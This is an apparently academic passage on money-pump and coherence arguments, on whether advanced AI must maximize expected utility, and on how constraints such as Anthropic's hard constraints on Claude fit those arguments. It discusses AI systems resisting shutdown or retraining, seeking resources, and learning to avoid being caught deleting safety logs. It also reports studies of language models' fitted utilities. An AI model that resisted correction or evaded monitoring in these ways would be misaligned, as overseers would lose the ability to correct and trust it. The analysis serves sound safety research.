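On Lazar's own Discount View, the reasons to save the five get weaker with each death but never disappear. Some of these reasons come from the value of the five people's lives, which stays the same after each failure. Others come from the respect you owe them, and Lazar thinks these can weaken. If you have already tried twice and killed two people, you show the five less disrespect by stopping than if you had never tried. They have also had a fair chance of rescue. After six deaths, more people would have died for the sake of the five than there are people to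 save.

Lazar doesn't specify a rate. Suppose, for illustration, that after n deaths saving the five is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/2)ⁿ of a death. You may then pull the lever when the chance of saving the five, multiplied by this value, is at least the chance of killing someone.

| Deaths already caused | Value of saving the five, in deaths | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
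| 1 | 0.7 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 65% |
| Very many | 0.4 | 71% |

The Prospective View would leave the last column at 50%. The Quota View would forbid any further risk after the first death.

For Lazar, it matters both that people have died and for whose sake you risked their lives. If five different people replaced the original five after the first death, your reasons to save the new five would be as strong as your reasons to save the original five were at the start. If you could pull the lever on only one of two identical tracks, you should help the people for whose sake nobody has died yet.

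One objection is that you couldn't tell someone standing at the lever what to do without first asking how many times she had already pulled it. Lazar replies that questions about promises and property also depend on the past.

Someone who accepts the Discount View takes past deaths into account, but that alone doesn't let a trader exploit her. The outcome in which the five survive after two people have died for their sake has the same value before her first attempt as after her second. Lazar says she should allow for this from the beginning. She can therefore work out in advance when she will stop, and she will still agree when the time comes. Ana's problem is different because the utility she assigns to the same complete history changes from Sunday to Monday. Adding more detail to that history doesn't remove the difference.

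### Is Ana's 0.2 really a loss?

It might still matter morally that Ana signed the contract and then bought her way out of it. The 0.2 is a loss unless sparing Ben after doing this is at least 0.2 better than sparing him without ever signing. She could say that paying for the release showed how seriously she takes Ben's claim not to be killed, but she would have taken it more seriously by never arranging to kill him.

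If the contract matters morally, it probably makes her history worse, which would protect her in a different way. Suppose that arranging to kill Ben already wrongs him on Sunday. If this wrong has a disutility of more than 3.9, she won't sign the contract, because signing would be worse than the −5 she gets by refusing. If the disutility is more than 4, she won't pay the trader to stay away either, because paying would also make sure she kills Ben.

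This changes her moral theory and what it requires in other cases. For instance, she must also refuse on Sunday to hire an accomplice who would make sure that she killed Ben, even if hiring him would prevent her from killing the five. A defender of time-relative constraints may well accept this, since arranging a killing is already doing something to the victim.

She could instead add a bonus of 0.2 to any history in which she pays the trader twice and ends up where she started. This would offset her payments, but if the trader charged 0.5 each time, the bonus would have to be 1. Nadia's objection to theft doesn't depend on what a trader charges her, and the number of people who have died for the sake of the five doesn't depend on what anyone would pay to pull the lever again.

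## What is left of coherence arguments about AI

If an outcome can include the path that led to it, someone who has been through a money pump can always insist that she got the outcome she wanted. This matters for predictions about AI as well as for ethics, because some writers have used money pumps to argue that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular among academics, and answers that a system that chooses in any other way will throw away things it values.

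This is usually called a coherence argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. If we can't represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, it will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So we can represent them as maximizing expected utility.
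4. Agents that maximize expected utility usually seek resources and resist being switched off or altered, because resources and survival help with almost any goal.
5. So advanced AI systems will usually do these things.

If coherence arguments work, we can predict a good deal about AI systems nobody has built yet. They also seem to be a problem for anyone who wants to put an AI system under a constraint. A system that refuses to do something forbidden, even when doing it would prevent more such acts, appears to accept a worse result than it could have had.

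### Any behaviour maximizes something

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah before replying to it. Take any system, and let its policy π be a complete account of what it does after every possible course of events. A history h records everything that happens, including the system's acts. Now define

U(h) = 1 if every act of the system in h is one that π prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

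If the system follows π, the history has utility 1 however chance events turn out, so π has an expected utility of 1. A policy that departs from π with probability d has an expected utility of 1 − d, so no alternative does better. The system therefore maximizes expected utility whatever π is, even if it is a robot that lies on the ground and twitches.

The word "every" matters because a robot that maximized its number of twitches would have a reason to keep itself running. Suppose the robot twitches once a minute and will be switched off after ten minutes, but could stay on for a hundred by spending the first minute pressing a button. It would twitch 99 times if it pressed the button and only 10 times if it didn't. Under Shah's function, however, a single press reduces the utility of the whole history to 0. Both robots maximize utility, but only the one maximizing its number of twitches behaves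 as step 4 predicts.

We used the same trick when we wrote a whole prospect into its outcomes. This is Broome's worry about empty axioms, applied to machines. Shah concludes that step 3 is true only in a sense that makes step 4 false. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe, and he thinks people may well build systems that pursue goals. But he regards this as a prediction about people and their methods, which can't be derived from a theorem about utility.

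### A system that must not delete logs

An AI system bound by a constraint is another example of Shah's point. Suppose a system that helps run a data centre must never delete a safety log, even to stop other systems from deleting more. When two other systems are each about to delete a log, it refuses to delete a different log to stop them both. If it can instead save one of the two logs by alerting an engineer, it does so.

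| What the system does | Utility if only lost logs count | Utility if its own deletions count 10 extra |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes one log to save two | −1 | −11 |
| Does nothing, and two logs are lost | −2 | −2 |
| Alerts an engineer, and one log is lost | −1 | −1 |

If outcomes record only how many logs are lost, the system chooses two losses over one in the first case and one loss over two in the second. No utility function of the number of lost logs fits both choices. Yet the system hasn't followed a dominated strategy, because its preferences depend on who deletes the logs. A trader can't exploit it either, for the same reason he couldn't exploit Nadia over the stolen $50.

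If outcomes also record who deleted the logs, the system maximizes expected utility in both cases, but step 4 doesn't follow, because we can no longer infer that the system will seek resources or resist being switched off. The coherence argument also fails if we leave the system's acts out of the outcomes, because step 1 is then false. A system can fail to maximize expected utility without losing anything it values.

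Richard Ngo, whom Grace cites as agreeing with Shah, reached a similar conclusion. He distinguished preferences about the state of the world at a moment, which leave out much that an agent might reasonably care about, from preferences about whole trajectories, which can fit any behaviour.

The utilities in the last column are much more informative than Shah's function, though. Suppose the system can save one log by an act that has probability p of making it delete another. The act gains 1 and has an expected loss of 11p, so the system should do it only if p is below about 9%. The same utilities also give the system a reason to seek resources. Every lost log lowers an outcome's utility, so more computers and wider authority would help the system protect logs, and the constraint rules out only one way of protecting them. A system whose only goal was never to delete a log itself could succeed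 by doing nothing. Whether a maximizer is dangerous depends on what it maximizes, and a constraint makes it safer only if the constraint forbids the dangerous acts.

### Is there a theorem behind the first step?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem proves step 1, although people often cite several. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect expected utility with axioms about preferences, and none is about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pump arguments are supposed to fill the gap, but they need further assumptions about how an agent chooses, so they aren't theorems.

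Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose a translation system has no preference between a faithful translation and a fluent one, and would still have none if the faithful one contained one small mistake. The system isn't indifferent between the two, because if it valued them equally, the mistake would make it prefer the fluent one. It could swap the faithful translation for the fluent one, then swap the fluent one for the faithful one with the mistake, and end up with something worse than it started with.

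But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the system has already turned down. A system that follows this policy won't accept the version with the mistake after giving up the faithful translation. The policy never requires the system to act against its preferences if it knows which offers are coming, can plan ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Gustafsson would object that options already turned down are sunk costs. But that objection is about what is rational, while step 2 is a prediction about what AI systems will do. An engineer could build a system that follows the policy even if doing so is irrational.

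Adam Bales finds a different gap, which matters for absolute bans. One way to represent such a ban is an ordered list with violations first, but such a list violates continuity. According to Bales, nobody has found a money pump against agents who violate continuity. The closest argument shows only that such an agent would pay a fixed price to avoid a risk, however small. Our system might spend a dollar to avoid a 10% chance of deleting a log, and another dollar to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be foolish, but each dollar reduces the risk, so the system doesn't suffer a certain loss. The main objection to ordered lists is still the paralysis that Huemer described.

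Bales also doubts step 2. Being easy to exploit is a weakness, but it may survive all the work developers will put into making AI systems capable. Company boards face fierce competition too, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards keep voting anyway, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle. People who take advantage of others usually do it by lying, making threats or knowing more, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Making a system fully consistent also takes computing power and effort that could go into something more useful. Bales expects pressure towards expected utility to produce at most an approximation, mainly where exploitation is a real danger.

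### Simple goals and conflicting ones

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's construction but asks when expected utility is the best way to predict what a system will do. To predict the twitching robot with Shah's function, we would have to model the world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the one with utility 1. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" makes the same predictions and is far shorter. By contrast, most people will predict a chess program's next move better by asking what would help it win than by working through its code. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. He expects most such systems to seek resources, since that is what we would do in their place.

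Shah replies that this may tell us more about our ignorance than about the system. Many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. A defender of Fernandez can say that the danger also depends on how good a system is at getting what it seems to want.

A preference for simple utility functions excludes Shah's utility function, at least when the behaviour has no simple pattern of consequences, but it doesn't exclude constraints. "Subtract 1 for every lost log and another 10 for every log you delete" is a very short rule, and removing the second half would hardly shorten it. If the simplest accurate description of a system mentions its own acts, Fernandez's test favours that description.

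Grace replies to Shah that an argument can change how likely a kind of behaviour is without making any behaviour impossible. She adds that a system that looks consistent from outside may be inconsistent inside. In her example, a digital assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it could have had for $5. An observer could say that it prefers this exact series of purchases. But if it chooses by comparing price and quality, and weights them differently in each comparison, then both it and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

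Grace thinks such changes will usually leave a system close to where it started but less conflicted. If it considers one red ball an even trade for either ten blue balls or fifteen, it will more probably settle on twelve than come to value some strange sequence of trades. Since it wastes less, it will probably pursue its goals more effectively. She doesn't claim that this guarantees advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

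Grace also concedes that preferences can be odd without being in conflict. If a system values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, nothing inside it creates pressure to change. But its owner, who would never give more than thirteen, may want to change it after being annoyed to find that it gave fifteen.

The system in the data centre is in the same position. It has no inner conflict about refusing to delete a log, so any pressure has to come from outside. An owner who cares only about how many logs survive has a reason to remove the constraint, but one who wants to be able to trust the system with the logs has a reason to keep it. So even if Grace is right about the pressure towards coherence, we can't infer that it works against constraints.

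Shah has since agreed that expected utility is not empty if we know how a system would behave in circumstances that never arise. But his utility function already uses the whole policy, which covers every circumstance. Knowing more about the policy helps only if the same outcome can occur in more than one choice, and that never happens if outcomes record the entire history.

### Training that rewards results

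The argument therefore needs a reason to leave most of the history out of the outcome, and Yudkowsky thinks training provides one. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many things and training strengthens whatever leads to high scores. If the score depends on results, a system that trades in circles will do badly, so training will remove the habit and any preference behind it, even though such a preference is logically possible.

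This argument is reasonable, and Shah can accept it because it adds the kind of premise he says is missing. The premise has to be that the score depends only on the final state of the world, so that any two histories ending in the same state receive the same score. The developers have in effect imposed one of Broome's requirements of indifference, though it comes from the scoring method and not from rationality. Under this scoring, it is equally bad for our system to delete a log and for another system to delete it, so training gives the constraint no support.

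Suppose a task is worth 10 points, and the system succeeds 60% of the time if it leaves the logs alone and 80% of the time if it deletes one that is in the way. The expected scores are 6 and 8, so training favours deletion. The developers can subtract 5 points whenever they notice a deletion. If they notice with probability q, the expected score for deleting a log is 8 − 5q, which is more than 6 whenever q is below 40%. With a penalty of 50, they would need to notice just over 4% of deletions. With either penalty, only the deletions they notice lower the score, so a system might learn to avoid being caught instead of learning not to delete logs.

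Developers can also train a system by judging its acts directly. Fortune (2026) describes a method used by the AI company Anthropic, in which a model criticizes and revises its own responses according to written principles. The training then depends on the response itself, regardless of what would have happened afterwards. Most developers can combine this approach with training on results. The more a system's training depends on distant results alone, the stronger the case for describing it with utilities that ignore its acts. Even then, the training directly shapes only what the system does in the situations it covers, and predicting what it will aim at elsewhere requires a further argument.

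### Utilities fitted to language models

Some researchers have tried to find out whether existing systems have consistent utilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

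P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for instance, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Unlike Shah's construction, the fit could have failed, because each description appeared in many different pairs.

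The results give less support to step 4. Larger models had more consistent preferences, but those preferences were more strongly against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. The models' moderate preference for other kinds of power showed no trend with model size. Larger models did tend to give lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

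One of their findings even counts against consistency. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the weight of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and such curves fitted larger models better. Suppose a reward n months away has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1n). Then $1,000 now is worth more than $1,500 in six months, which is worth about $938. But if we postpone both by two years, they are worth about $294 and $375, so the larger sum is worth more. If the weights depend only on the remaining wait, the model's choice will switch to the $1,000 as the date approaches, as Ana's choice does between Sunday and Monday.

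The question about states of the world would also miss many constraints. Our data-centre system would say it prefers one lost log to two, but would still refuse to delete one log to save two. We would have to include the system's own acts in the descriptions, or watch what it does, to discover the constraint.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) think that fitting utilities to a fixed set of answers is too easy a test. (Lazar is the philosopher whose work on deontology and risk we have been using.) They took 100 of the descriptions used in the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, so that each step up increased whatever made the outcome worth choosing. They compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall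 as A gets better. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, since choosing an option one fewer time out of twenty at a single step counts as a failure. But a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass. If the seven rates were all different and in random order, only one comparison in 5,040 would pass, so the models' answers are far from random, though often inconsistent.

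The test depends on an assumption about which version of an outcome is better. One language model wrote the versions, another checked them, and people reviewed them. A tested model could be consistent and still fail if it applied a different standard for what makes an outcome worth choosing. As with Broome's cycles, we can't rule anything out without such an assumption.

Fitted utilities may also depend on what a model is used for. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly the same across deployment contexts, but the rates at which models would exchange one outcome for another changed by large factors. If the extra penalty for deleting a log fell from 10 to 4 in some contexts, our system would still rank the three outcomes in the table the same way, but it would accept a 20% risk of deleting a log instead of 9%. We could write the context into the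 outcomes and call the system consistent again, but then we could predict little about its choices in one context from its choices in another.

Step 4 also requires that a system act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations) and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked this outcome in either its top third or its bottom third.

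A panel of three language models, which didn't know what was at stake, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models doing the work were capable of better, since the panel preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make a special effort. So in these tasks, an outcome's rank predicted whether a model would choose it when asked, but not whether the model would work harder for it. A single piece of writing is a limited test, and a system that works towards a goal for days might behave differently.

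The models did respond to one kind of outcome. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the panel preferred their work over work done with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and they removed outright refusals before the comparison. The result looks more like reluctance to take part than like the pursuit of a goal, although it could also be a trained reaction to alarming words.

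### Constraints on Claude

At least one developer gives its models explicit constraints. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. The company relies mostly on Claude's judgement, but it also sets "hard constraints", which it describes as bright lines for high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in. One of them, according to Fortune, is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) mentions another, not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

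In this form, the rule about bioweapons limits what Claude does and doesn't require it to minimize the number of bioweapons attacks. Claude can always comply by refusing to help. To minimize attacks, it might have to spy on laboratories, break into computers and acquire as much influence as it could, so step 4 of the coherence argument would apply in full.

But a ban on one's own acts can create a reason to resist interference if it covers later acts as well as present ones. Suppose a model expects that if it refuses to help with an attack today, someone will retrain it, and it will then help with five attacks. This is the same problem Ana has with her own later killings, and the answer depends on how much weight the ban puts on present and later violations. In the second row, as before, a present violation has ten times the weight of a later one.

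| What the ban tells the model to minimize | Does it help today to avoid the retraining? | Does the ban give it a reason to resist the retraining in other ways? |
|---|---|---|
| All its violations, now and later | Yes, since 1 is less than 5 | Yes |
| All its violations, with present ones counting 10 | No, since 10 is more than 5 | Yes |
| Only its present violations | No | No |

When we considered promises, the last rule looked defective because it gave Sylvia no reason to make a phone call today that would help her keep her word next week. For an AI system, the same defect may be an advantage. A constraint that gives no weight to later violations can't give the system a motive to escape correction. It also gives the system no reason to take precautions, such as checking that nobody will trick it into a violation tomorrow. The system's other values would have to supply those reasons, and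 they might also give it reasons to resist retraining. A developer who wanted to rule out such resistance would need a separate constraint against it.

A trader could exploit a system that follows the last rule by paying it a trivial sum to sign a contract like Ana's and then charging it a great deal to be released from it. A developer could also forbid such contracts, or accept the risk of losing some money. If the alternative is a system that resists retraining, a developer may have good reason to build one that sometimes follows a dominated strategy, and step 2 of the coherence argument would then be false by design.

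<!-- Editor: the supplied pages did not contain the constitution's own hard-constraints passage. The section therefore does not state whether those constraints hold when complying now leads to later violations, and treats the question conditionally. Please check the text. -->
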